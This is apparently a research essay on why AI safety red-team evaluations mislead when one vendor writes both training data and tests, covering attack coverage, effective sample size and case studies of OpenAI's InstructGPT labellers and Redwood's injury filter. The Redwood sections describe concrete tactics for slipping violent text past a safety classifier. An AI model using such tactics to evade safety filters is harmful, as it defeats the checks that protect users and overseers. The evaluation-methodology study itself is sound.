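The test gives an attack success rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%. The rate for real attacks is 0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.7%, nearly six times as high. Attack C accounts for 12 of those 13.7 points. A larger test with the vendor's mix of attacks would still give 2.4%.

A few examples of C would help a great deal. If C made up 5% of a 1,000-prompt test and the rest kept the same proportions of A and B, the test would include 50 prompts of kind C, and about 20 of them would succeed. The overall score would be 4.3%, still far too low. But a developer who looked at each kind separately would see that 40% of the C prompts succeeded, and one who also knew the real mix of attacks could reweight the results to get 13.7%. Reweighting can't make this correction if the test has no examples of C.

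The calculation assumes that A, B and C do not overlap, and that the vendor's prompts of kinds A and B succeed as often as real ones do. It also assumes that training on A and B did little to protect the model against C. If refusal carried over well, C might succeed 5% of the time instead of 40%, and the real rate would be 3.2%, close to the test's. Finally, it assumes that attackers use a fixed mix of the three, but they are likely to notice that C works and use it more, which would move the real rate towards 40%.

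Software testers face the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues note that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that results from one environment can't predict its reliability in another. Kaur (2026) applies this to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that a safety evaluation needs three things: enough prompts to separate a real difference from chance, prompts that represent what the model will face in use, and some assurance that a good result reflects a general property of the model rather than training for the test. More prompts help only with the first, and using the same vendor for training data and tests mainly threatens the other two.

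### How much a thousand prompts are worth

Collecting enough prompts is harder than it looks because prompts by the same person tend to be similar. Suppose 20 writers each write 50 prompts for a 1,000-prompt test. If a writer relies on a favourite trick, most of that writer's prompts may succeed or fail together, and the fiftieth adds little to what the first few have shown.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts by the same writer. If 12% of all prompts succeed and ρ is 0.2, then once one of a writer's prompts has succeeded, another has about a 30% chance of succeeding. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per writer. Here m is 50, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 1,000 prompts carry about as much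 information as 93 independent ones.

Adding writers helps much more than adding prompts. If the same 20 people wrote 10,000 prompts, the effective size would rise only from 93 to 99, and it could never exceed 100 however many more they wrote. If 100 people wrote ten prompts each, the total would still be 1,000, but the effective size would be about 357. A developer can run into this limit when it tries to make its test writer-disjoint. Reserving 20 of a vendor's 120 writers for the test and using the other 100 for training removes the shared writers but also makes the test less precise.

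The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It could be lower if the vendor's instructions require each writer to vary their attacks, or higher if writers reuse whatever worked before. At ρ = 0.05, the 1,000 prompts would count as about 290 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.5 as about 39. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when ρ = 1, each group of related test questions counts as a single observation, which here would leave only 20.

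Measured values of this correlation vary widely in other kinds of AI test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, found a correlation of about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule, and its effective sample size was about 130. These results show that 0.2 is not an extreme value, but neither study groups its material by writer, so they don't show that it is right for red teamers. The calculation also assumes that all writers contribute equally and that the 20 are a random sample of possible attackers. If none of them would think of attack C, the correction widens the margin of error around 2.4% but brings the estimate no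 closer to 13.7%.

The margin of error grows considerably. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 prompts succeed, a rate of 12%. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 14%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied the similar problem of texts grouped by author and found that accurate intervals need two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the small number of authors. With both corrections, the interval in this example runs from about 7% to 21%. If a developer ran two such tests with different writers and measured 12% before a round of safety training and 8% after it, the developer could not be confident that the training had any effect.

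Dependence between prompts also weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. Kaur calculates how much such a result should shift the odds between a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safer one that does so for 0.5%. By her formula, no successes in 1,000 independent prompts would cut the odds that the model is the less safe one by a factor of about 150, and no successes in 138 would halve them. If 1,000 prompts from 20 writers are equivalent to only 93 independent ones, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.6. This conversion is rough, because the effective sample size describes the precision of an average, not the strength of the evidence from a test with no successes.

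## How can one vendor's training data and tests come to resemble each other?

Even companies that work separately will overlook some of the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for anyone to think of. When one vendor makes both the training data and the test, other channels can also make the two similar. The table lists six, none of which requires anyone to cheat. It marks a channel as documented if a named source shows it operating in safety data, plausible if the evidence comes only from other kinds of data work or covers just one of the two, training data or tests, and unknown if only reasoning supports it.

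| Channel | Status | Usual effect on the measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reused, reworded or resold | Plausible | Lowers it |
| The same workers | Documented | Lowers it |
| The same harm guidelines | Plausible | Lowers it if the rules are lenient or leave something out |
| The same tools, including language models | Plausible | Lowers it |
| Quality checks that favour familiar attacks | Unknown | Lowers it, unless the check accepts only attacks that worked |
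| Test failures turned into training data | Documented | Lowers it on the next test |

### Prompts used twice

A vendor that has paid workers for 20,000 attack prompts can reuse them. It could sell some to a developer for training and later build that developer's test from the rest, or change the names and settings in old prompts and deliver them as new ones. Suppose 40% of a test consists of reworded training prompts, and the trained model gives harmful answers to 1% of these and 10% of the new prompts. The measured rate of harmful answers will be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%, although the rate for new attacks is 10%.

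The evidence that vendors supply the same data for training and testing comes from tests of skill, such as the coding datasets that Toloka licenses for both purposes. Surge AI's 2026 benchmark HANDBOOK.md tests whether agents can follow company policies of up to 124 pages. Surge describes it as a set of reinforcement learning environments. Developers also train agents in such environments, so Surge could sell similar tasks as training data without changing their form.

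Surge also says that Anthropic cited GDP.pdf, the benchmark behind Surge's own training experiment, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Surge therefore has many training tasks in the same format as a test that Anthropic cited. This is not evidence that Anthropic bought any of them.

Scale AI has described a procedure for making both tests and training data. For ToolComp, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, a model drafts each step of a solution, and human annotators mark the step as right or wrong and rewrite it if it is wrong. In the version for synthetic training data, a language model does the rewriting. Tests and training data made in these ways would have the same format and much the same standard for a correct step, even if they had no questions in common.

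Attack prompts may be harder to reuse. A customer that owns its prompts, as MLCommons does, can forbid the vendor to resell them, and old attacks become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses they exploit. If reuse happens in safety work, it is most likely to involve a prompt library that the vendor keeps updating, like the one Appen offers its customers.

### The same people on both sides

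*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at Anthropic in which the same workers produced both red-team attacks and safety training data. Anthropic hired the 324 workers itself, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Each worker talked to a chatbot and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness.

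Anthropic then used the reward model to build safer chatbots. One type wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that scored highest. Anthropic trained another type with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Workers from the same red team attacked these chatbots too, without knowing which type they were attacking.

Ganguli and colleagues measured success partly by the workers' own ratings and partly by a harmlessness score. The workers attacking the safer chatbots were the same people whose choices had shaped them, and the harmlessness score was learned from those choices too. Among the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack. The experiment can't show whether people outside the project would have found them as difficult.

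Even with a large workforce, a small group can write most of both the training data and the tests. About 50 of Anthropic's workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or about 620 each. If Anthropic had set aside a random tenth of the attacks as a test and trained on the rest, each of these workers would have had, on average, about 62 attacks in the test and 560 in the training data.

The number of workers two projects at a vendor share depends mainly on how many people qualify for both. Suppose a vendor picks 300 people for a training project and later 100 for a test. If it picks at random from 30,000 workers, it should expect one person to be on both. If only 500 workers are qualified to write attacks, it should expect 60. A vendor that invites back its best performers will have more overlap.

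Workers move between kinds of project. Nieman Lab lists labelling training data, drafting test prompts and grading outputs among the tasks on Scale's platform Outlier and others like it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", follows a woman it calls Katya through three projects at the vendor Mercor. She first wrote sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging them, then rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, and finally wrote questions meant to make the model fail. Her managers referred only to "the client", so she could not tell whether she was producing both training data and tests for the same model. None of her projects appears to have concerned safety.

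Some people may also work for several vendors at once, so using different vendors for training data and tests might not fully separate the people who write them. Bianet describes full-time employees taking on this work as a side job and names five platforms that recruit from the same kinds of people, but it doesn't report how many people work on more than one.

### The same rules about harm

Harm guidelines are usually confidential, but a few have become public. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document, titled "Updated Safety Guidance", that anyone with the link could open. Its introduction told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do more. The document also said that a worker who kept marking acceptable answers as unsafe might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it".

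Under the rules, a chatbot should refuse someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it may give a general explanation to someone who asks how people do it. Surge told workers that medical advice was never allowed, whereas AILuminate accepts it with a disclaimer. The same answer about a drug could therefore pass one test and fail another, and a model may fail an outside test more often only because that test has stricter rules.

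An omission in a vendor's labeling rules does more damage when the vendor uses the same rules for training data and tests. The Surge document told workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". People disagree about whether such claims are harmful, but a vendor that used this rule for both would neither train a model to avoid them nor count them in its tests.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. Inc. described it as guidance for contract workers and said it was last updated on July 16, 2024. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that Surge used the document's rules to judge a test.

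A developer can also create the overlap by giving its own rules to every contractor. In 2025, Reuters obtained a Meta document that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reuters reported that the rules allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed some of the worst passages, according to TechRadar's *Meta's AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety*. Any vendor that judged a test by the original rules would have passed those conversations, even if its workers were entirely separate from the people who made the training data.

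A vendor may also add rules of its own, which are harder for a developer to notice. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* relays a Business Insider report about a spreadsheet of approved and banned sources for work on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that Surge, the vendor, had made the list without Anthropic's involvement or knowledge. Surge declined to comment on that point. The list covered sources, not harm, but it suggests that a developer could rewrite its guidelines for a test while the vendor's workers kept following the vendor's own rule from the training project.

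The examples in instructions also shape the data. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 datasets of language tasks, mostly question answering, written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant wording. The workers copied that wording in 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items. For two of the datasets, it was much rarer in items that workers had written without seeing any examples.

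To measure the effect on scores, Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the full datasets and split each test into items with and without the dominant wording. The smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on items with it and 52.4 on the others, while the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. When they trained the smaller models only on items with the dominant wording, the gap grew from 4 points to almost 14.

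The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the larger ones were less sensitive to wording. The items were also questions with right answers, so the figures can't be carried over to attacks. But people writing attacks probably copy examples too, so a vendor that shows its red teamers five example attacks at the start of every project should expect many variations on those five in both the training data and the test.

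### The same tools, and workers who use chatbots

Two people who never meet can write similar attacks if both ask the same chatbot for help. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free text, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true number is probably higher, since nobody can detect such text reliably and the most experienced researchers reported it more often. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to write text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted doing so.

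The concern for testing is that text written with AI is less varied. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 14 noticed it because different workers gave very similar answers. Most then removed the suspect text, but six kept it and treated it no differently.

These researchers mostly used open platforms, and commercial vendors say they are stricter. According to 凤凰网, all the data companies forbid workers from using AI, and employees describe a constant fight to filter out AI-written work. One retail specialist had to write requests that would make a model fail. After her time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half, she asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

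An older case involves a Scale project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were told to check entries with a program said to detect ChatGPT's writing. Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached a customer.

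Neither case involved attacks on a model's safety rules. Safety work may differ, because commercial chatbots often refuse to help write dangerous requests. A worker who depends on one would submit mostly mild attacks, and a test full of mild attacks has a low attack success rate. Buying the test from another vendor may not help much if its workers use the same few chatbots.

Automated testing tools can also make a vendor's tests resemble its training data. Ganguli and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model generated attacks from a starting set of about 5,000 conversations between people and chatbots. Their own dataset is larger, and they suggest that others could use it to build both attack generators and classifiers that recognise harmful answers. If a vendor built both tools from one dataset and also sold that dataset for training, the test's attacks and its judge would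 both come from the training data. Whether any vendor works this way is unknown.

### Quality checks that favour the familiar

Vendors' review of work before delivery can narrow the range of what gets through. Surge AI puts each task in its DAYJOB tax benchmark through three layers of expert review for "correctness, completeness, and solvability". This suits tax tasks, which need a right answer. For an attack, the nearest equivalent to a right answer is harm that a reviewer can confirm quickly. If a model's advice is dangerous only because of something the user mentioned ten messages earlier, the harm takes longer to confirm, and a hurried reviewer may send the attack back.

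Suppose workers submit equal numbers of obvious and subtle attacks, and reviewers accept 90% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. A third of the accepted attacks will be subtle. If workers then submit the two kinds in the proportions accepted last time, the subtle share of accepted attacks falls to 20% in the next round and 11% in the one after. A vendor that reviewed both its training data and its tests this way would end up with few subtle attacks in either, and a developer would see a low attack success rate.

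Automated review could make the filtering more uniform across projects. Scale AI wrote in July 2025 that it was investing in research on "autoraters", language model agents that check the quality of expert data. If an autorater fails to recognise when a type of attack has succeeded, that type could disappear from every project it checks.

This is only an inference, however. Surge's review and Scale's research concern professional and scientific tasks, and there are no figures for how often reviewers reject unusual attacks. Anthropic's red team had different incentives, because Ganguli and colleagues paid workers a fixed amount for each set of five conversations and asked them to be creative.

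A check can also push the measured rate up. 凤凰网 reports that AI developers sometimes want only problems that their model can't yet solve, so vendors pay workers to write "stumpers", requests that make it fail. A vendor could likewise keep only the attacks that worked against the current model. Such a test looks very hard, but some of the attacks may have worked only by chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

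Suppose every attack has a 20% chance of success on each try, and the vendor keeps only the ones that worked once. The delivered attacks then have a recorded success rate of 100%, but if the developer runs them again on the unchanged model, about 20% will succeed. A developer that did safety training before the rerun could mistake the whole drop for improvement.

### Failures that come back as training data

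Once a developer trains a model on the attacks a test found, repeating that test no longer measures how the model handles new attacks. Training on red-team findings is an old practice and often sensible. Ganguli and colleagues include updating the model in their definition of red teaming, OpenAI does this training before releases, and Toloka sells it as a service.

Scale AI has built the link between training data and tests into an evaluation product. In *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025), it announced new features for Scale Evaluation, its platform for comparing models and finding their weaknesses. When human evaluators mark an answer as poor, they write a sentence explaining why. Software groups similar explanations into "error modes" and labels each one, for example as a failure to follow instructions about prose style. Developers can then see which errors are most common in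 each language or kind of task.

Scale also offers guidance on fixing the errors, which may mean "retraining on targeted data or delaying a release until problems are resolved". It doesn't say that the customer has to buy the data from Scale, but the announcement ends by inviting readers with a "data bottleneck" to let Scale match them with experts. The announcement also quotes an unnamed research lead at one of the five leading AI labs, who says the lab started with more than 10,000 test cases a week on its model's languages, then doubled the volume and added more languages. All the errors Scale mentions, including contradictions and misleading citations, concern quality rather than safety.

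A safety test might have ten kinds of attack, with 100 prompts of each. If three kinds succeed 30% of the time, for 90 successes, and the other seven succeed 30 times in total, the overall success rate is 12%. The developer then buys training data for those three kinds, and their success rate falls to 3%. A new test with the same ten kinds gives 9 + 30 = 39 successes, or 3.9%.

The model does improve on those three kinds of attack, but the second test still covers no kinds outside the list. As the developer repeats the cycle, the score approaches zero and becomes a worse measure of how the model handles unlisted attacks. A vendor can slow this by adding new kinds to each test, but then scores from successive tests aren't comparable.

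### When inside knowledge makes a test harder

A vendor that made the training data knows something about what is missing from it, and could aim its test at those gaps. Developers already give testers some inside information to help them aim their tests. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI may tell outside red teamers about a model's known limits, its existing safeguards and the risk areas that matter most. OpenAI's own staff generally make the first choice of areas to test, because they have seen earlier results and know how the model was developed. A vendor could add to those areas the categories, languages and attack styles that its workers had covered thinly.

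Suppose 70% of real attacks are of kinds that the training covered and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 30% are of kinds that it missed and succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 10.4%. If a vendor uses its records to devote half of a 1,000-prompt test to the missed kinds, the test will find about 160 successful attacks, compared with 104 in a test that follows the real mix. This gives the developer more failures to fix, but the 16% score overstates the real success rate unless the developer reweights the results to match the real mix.

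A vendor can use its records to find where its coverage is thin, but the records won't include attacks that none of its people thought of. The vendor also needs a reason to look for gaps, such as a developer asking for failures. If the developer instead asks for "another 5,000 prompts like the last batch," the vendor will probably supply similar prompts.

Confidentiality terms can make a vendor's training data and tests more or less alike. The workers in 凤凰网's report knew their projects only by code names, and their contracts barred them from naming a client, even to colleagues, if they found out who it was. If a vendor keeps its files as separate as its workers, prompts from a training project won't end up in a test by accident. But the people writing the test also won't know what the training data left out, so they can't target those gaps.

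Contract terms do much less to stop workers' habits from carrying over between projects. A worker who has spent a month writing one style of attack will bring it to the next project, and the contract can stop them from telling the developer that they worked on both.

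## What did studies with the same vendors on both sides find?

In 2022, OpenAI and Redwood Research each published a study in which workers from the same vendors helped both train and test a model. OpenAI found that new workers from those vendors liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the workers who had produced its training data did. Redwood trained a filter on contractors' attacks, and contractors then took about twice as long to get past it. Redwood's own staff still got past the filter, and the failures they found were more serious than most of the contractors'.

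### OpenAI's held-out labellers

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to prompts, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own and graded their written answers from 1 to 7. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6. Once hired, contractors could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

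A team chosen and coached in this way may pass its habits on to the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had one fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. If the same contractors then judge the finished model, they may approve of the hedging because OpenAI taught them to.

OpenAI also had its second group of judges compare the answers, to see whether the model had merely learned its trainers' tastes. These "held-out" labellers came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labellers did. They also agreed with one another more often, on 77.3% (±1.3 points) of comparisons, compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the training labellers.

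The held-out labellers' higher agreement does not mean they were better judges. They may have compared answers that differed more in quality, which makes agreement easier. OpenAI also wanted a training team that could together recognise sensitive speech about many different groups, and such a team may disagree more. Still, if months of coaching had given the training labellers preferences of their own, I would expect them to agree with one another more than newcomers do.

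OpenAI's other check used the reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. OpenAI divided its training labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the choices of a different set of four groups. The models correctly predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, and those of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time.

The reward model correctly predicts a training labeller's choice 72.4% of the time, which is about as often as two training labellers agree with each other (72.6%). With new labellers, its accuracy falls to 69.6%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model keeps 19.6 of the 22.4 points it had gained over guessing, or about 88%. Differences between people may account for less than the full 2.8-point drop. If OpenAI measured the 72.4% on comparisons that the model had already seen in training,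 part of the drop would come from memorised choices.

### What OpenAI's checks left unchanged

Both checks used different people but the same vendors, and OpenAI wrote all the instructions. Different customers wrote the test prompts and the training prompts, but both sets came from a web page where customers try out OpenAI's models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

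The held-out labellers were probably also similar to the training labellers, since they came from the same vendors. Of the 19 training labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and about 60% were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American.

The 2.8-point gap measures only the tastes on which these vendors' workers differ from one another, so it can't detect a taste they all share. Suppose the workers tend to like long answers and most other people don't. A reward model trained on four groups would learn this preference and correctly use it to predict the fifth group's choices. If the preference added five points to the model's accuracy, it would add them for all five groups, and the gap would still be 2.8 points.

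OpenAI could have learned more about the vendors by training the reward model on judgments from Upwork workers and testing it on judgments from Scale AI workers. Both groups would still have followed OpenAI's instructions and judged answers to its customers' prompts. Other researchers have gone further by replacing the writers or the source of the prompts.

The checks also measured the general quality of answers, not safety. Labellers recorded harmful answers, but these were so rare on customers' prompts that OpenAI could not find statistically significant differences between its models. Using many more held-out labellers would not have solved this, because few of the prompts were likely to lead to harmful answers.

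OpenAI did find a difference in toxicity when it changed the prompts. It gave the models RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive, and had labellers rate how toxic the continuations were. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, but about as toxic without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. This doesn't contradict the 85% preference for InstructGPT, since toxicity and overall quality are different measures. But a developer that relied on customers' prompts would have missed the result, whoever judged the answers.

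### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood tested whether training on attacks could make a system almost never fail in one particular way. In its artificial task, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. An injury means anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Redwood built a filter rather than retraining the story-writing model. The filter is a second model that estimates the probability that the new sentence contains an injury and rejects the sentence if the estimate is too high.

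*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which contractors did most of the human work on both sides. Redwood found them mainly through Upwork and Surge. More than 100 people labelled text, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about a tenth of which contained an injury, and then added three batches of attacks.

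For the first batch, contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the filter rated less than 5% likely to contain one. Redwood trained on 1,492 of these. It then had GPT-3 paraphrase them, which produced 12,514 more. For the last batch, contractors rewrote violent excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 attacks.

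Surge AI looked for attackers with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. It reported that simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed. One trick that worked was to write that a character must press a button before a timer runs out to stop a crate from crushing her legs, and then to write only that the timer ran out. Another was to describe blood as "wine-colored wetness". Once its workers had found a few such strategies, Surge had them explore variations. This is a good way to produce many attacks quickly, but much of the training data may then rest on a few ideas.

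Redwood then had contractors attack four versions of the filter, one from before the attack training and one from after each batch. Over 14 days, each contractor worked on one version a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. Two other contractors checked that each successful attack contained an injury, and a third settled any disagreement. Redwood measured the average working time per success. The table compares the original filter with the one trained on all three batches, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

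| Filter | Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | Minutes per successful attack, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After training on attacks | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Training on the attacks made the filter about 2.2 times as hard to beat without the tool (interval 1.5 to 3.5) and twice as hard with it. The random order and separate checkers guard against contractors who go easy on the new filter or count attacks that didn't work. They don't help if the contractors test the filter with the same few ideas that they or their colleagues had already put into the training data.

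### Ordinary stories as a second test

Redwood also tested the filter without any attackers, on 100,033 ordinary excerpts. Contractors found injuries in 2,447 of them. The original filter and the filter trained on all the attacks each missed two of these injuries.

This test was too small to confirm or refute the gain that Redwood measured with attackers. Redwood had set both filters to reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, a limit so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The filters missed so little that even halving the failure rate would probably have changed the count only from two to one.

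The ordinary test also shared a source with the training data, because the same story-writing model wrote the last sentence of the excerpts in both. Redwood had meant to train this model on a large archive of fan fiction, but it used only the first part of the archive, in order of file name, so the model was trained on a great many stories about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Ziegler whether this had affected the results, since characters in *Alice in Wonderland* or the *Animorphs* books are hurt in different ways from characters in spy stories. Ziegler agreed that the test might cover only a particular kind of injury. The rate of two misses in 2,447 may therefore be a good estimate for stories like Alex Rider's but not for stories in general. Hiring a new vendor to label the test would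 not have fixed this, because the accident happened at Redwood.

A misunderstanding with a vendor also affected the test labels. In training, Redwood treated contractors' "Unsure" answers as injuries. The vendor left that option out when labelling the ordinary test, so Redwood removed it for the test attacks too, for consistency. Many ambiguous attacks then received a "Yes" and counted as successes. This probably made the trained filter look somewhat easier to beat than it was, because contractors who attacked it relied more on ambiguous injuries.

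### The failures that contractors did not find

Most of the contractors' successful attacks contained indirect injuries. In one against the fully trained filter, a character says she tried slitting someone's throat because a friend had made it look easy the day before. The new sentence counts as an injury only because it implies that the friend had also cut a throat. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each version of the filter for seriousness, without knowing which version they had beaten, and found those on later versions somewhat milder. Judged by the contractors' attacks alone, the training had made failures rarer and less serious.

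A Redwood researcher then used the same tool for about an hour and found a much worse failure. The sentence that got through describes a man's heart exploding and killing him instantly. Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers on their team used different heuristics from the contractors, and that the attacks people find depend greatly on who is looking.

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. A colleague had since found, after about 40 minutes, another description of a violent death that the filter passed. The victim's eyes explode, but the filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

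The post also shows that the filter had learned much less from the attacks than Redwood had hoped. Redwood tested it on tool-assisted attacks that had been kept out of training, most of which contractors had labelled as injuries. The filter caught such attacks only because its limit was very strict. If it had rejected only sentences it rated more likely than not to contain an injury, it would have let through more than 99% of them. Ziegler attributed the filter's limited learning partly to its size. It had 304 million parameters, and GPT-3 has more than 500 times as many.

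Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising "telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks. For example, the tool's replacement words often made a story read strangely, so the filter could have learned to flag strange wording without learning any more about injuries. That would slow down attackers who used the same tool and tactics, but it wouldn't help the filter catch violence described in plain English.

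He also wrote that many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. Redwood had updated the filter only once while it collected the tool-assisted attacks, so a tactic that worked usually kept working. Ziegler thought that frequent retraining on small batches would have made old tactics fail and pushed contractors to find new ones. He told Filan that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and had probably not explored the full range.

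Quintin Pope, a commenter on the post, tried the exploding-eyes story on GPT-3. GPT-3 missed the injury when he asked about it directly, but found it when he told it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that he wasn't surprised a different model caught an attack aimed at Redwood's filter, and that the important question was how easily someone with the tool could beat a given model. I think Thomas is right. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 or Redwood's filter and would catch the exploding-eyes injury, but an attacker would look for something else. Ziegler and colleagues likewise expected a larger filter to make fewer mistakes without changing the basic problem.

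### Were the researchers simply stronger attackers?

Redwood's researchers had built the filter and the tool, knew what kind of failure would embarrass the project, and could spend an hour on a single attack. People with those advantages might find serious failures in any filter, including one trained on a different vendor's attacks. So the exploding heart example doesn't prove that a vendor's workers can't test a model trained on their colleagues' attacks.

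Redwood's instructions may explain even more. According to the dmz post, the team could not blame the contractors for the borderline attacks, because it had told them to push the filter's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that is to write about something that barely counts as an injury. A second vendor with the same instructions would probably have written similar attacks. As Ziegler says, Redwood would have done better to ask for the most violent sentence that could get past the filter.

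Timing the same attackers on the filter before and after training would help separate the effect of attacker strength from the effect of overlap. A stronger attacker should be faster against both versions, so the training should slow strong and weak attackers by a similar factor. If the training mostly taught the filter to recognise the contractors' habits, it should slow the contractors much more than other attackers. The first row of this table comes from Redwood's measurements without the tool, and the other two are invented.

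| Attackers | Minutes before training | Minutes after training | Slowed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's contractors | 20 | 44 | 2.2 |
| Outsiders, if they are only stronger | 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Outsiders, if the filter learned only the contractors' habits | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Redwood's evidence about its researchers is mainly the two violent sentences they found, one in about an hour and the other in about 40 minutes. Both times are longer than the contractors' average of 26 minutes, but the researchers were looking for something harder to find. Without the researchers' times against the original filter, nobody can calculate the factor by which their times changed.

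One of Redwood's results suggests that the filter learned more than surface habits. Training on the handwritten attacks and the paraphrases made the filter harder to beat with the tool, before Redwood had trained it on any attacks made with it. So the filter's defences carried over from one method of attack to another. They may not have carried over to attacks by other people, though, because contractors from the same pool used both methods, and GPT-3 had paraphrased attacks that contractors wrote.

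My best guess is that the instructions account for most of the difference in seriousness, and that the contractors' repeated tactics account for an unknown part of the doubling in time. Redwood could also have avoided some of the repetition without changing vendors by retraining the filter more often.

OpenAI's more reassuring result is compatible with Redwood's, because OpenAI's held-out labellers only chose between answers a model had already written. Redwood's contractors had to think of the attacks themselves, and attacks that nobody thinks of are never judged. New people from the same vendor may therefore be a reasonable check on judges but a weak one on attackers. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many other ways.

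## How much do scores change when the writers or the source change?

A developer can measure the effect of shared writers by training a model, then testing it first on new examples by the people who wrote the training data and then on examples by people who didn't. Researchers have done this with exam-style questions and hate speech, and have run looser versions with chatbot safety filters. Neither OpenAI nor Redwood did quite this with attackers. The score usually falls on the second test, by anywhere from about one point to more than 50. A fall can mean that the first test was too close to the training data, or only that the second test was harder.

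### Models that recognise the writer

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A few workers wrote much of the material, including one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

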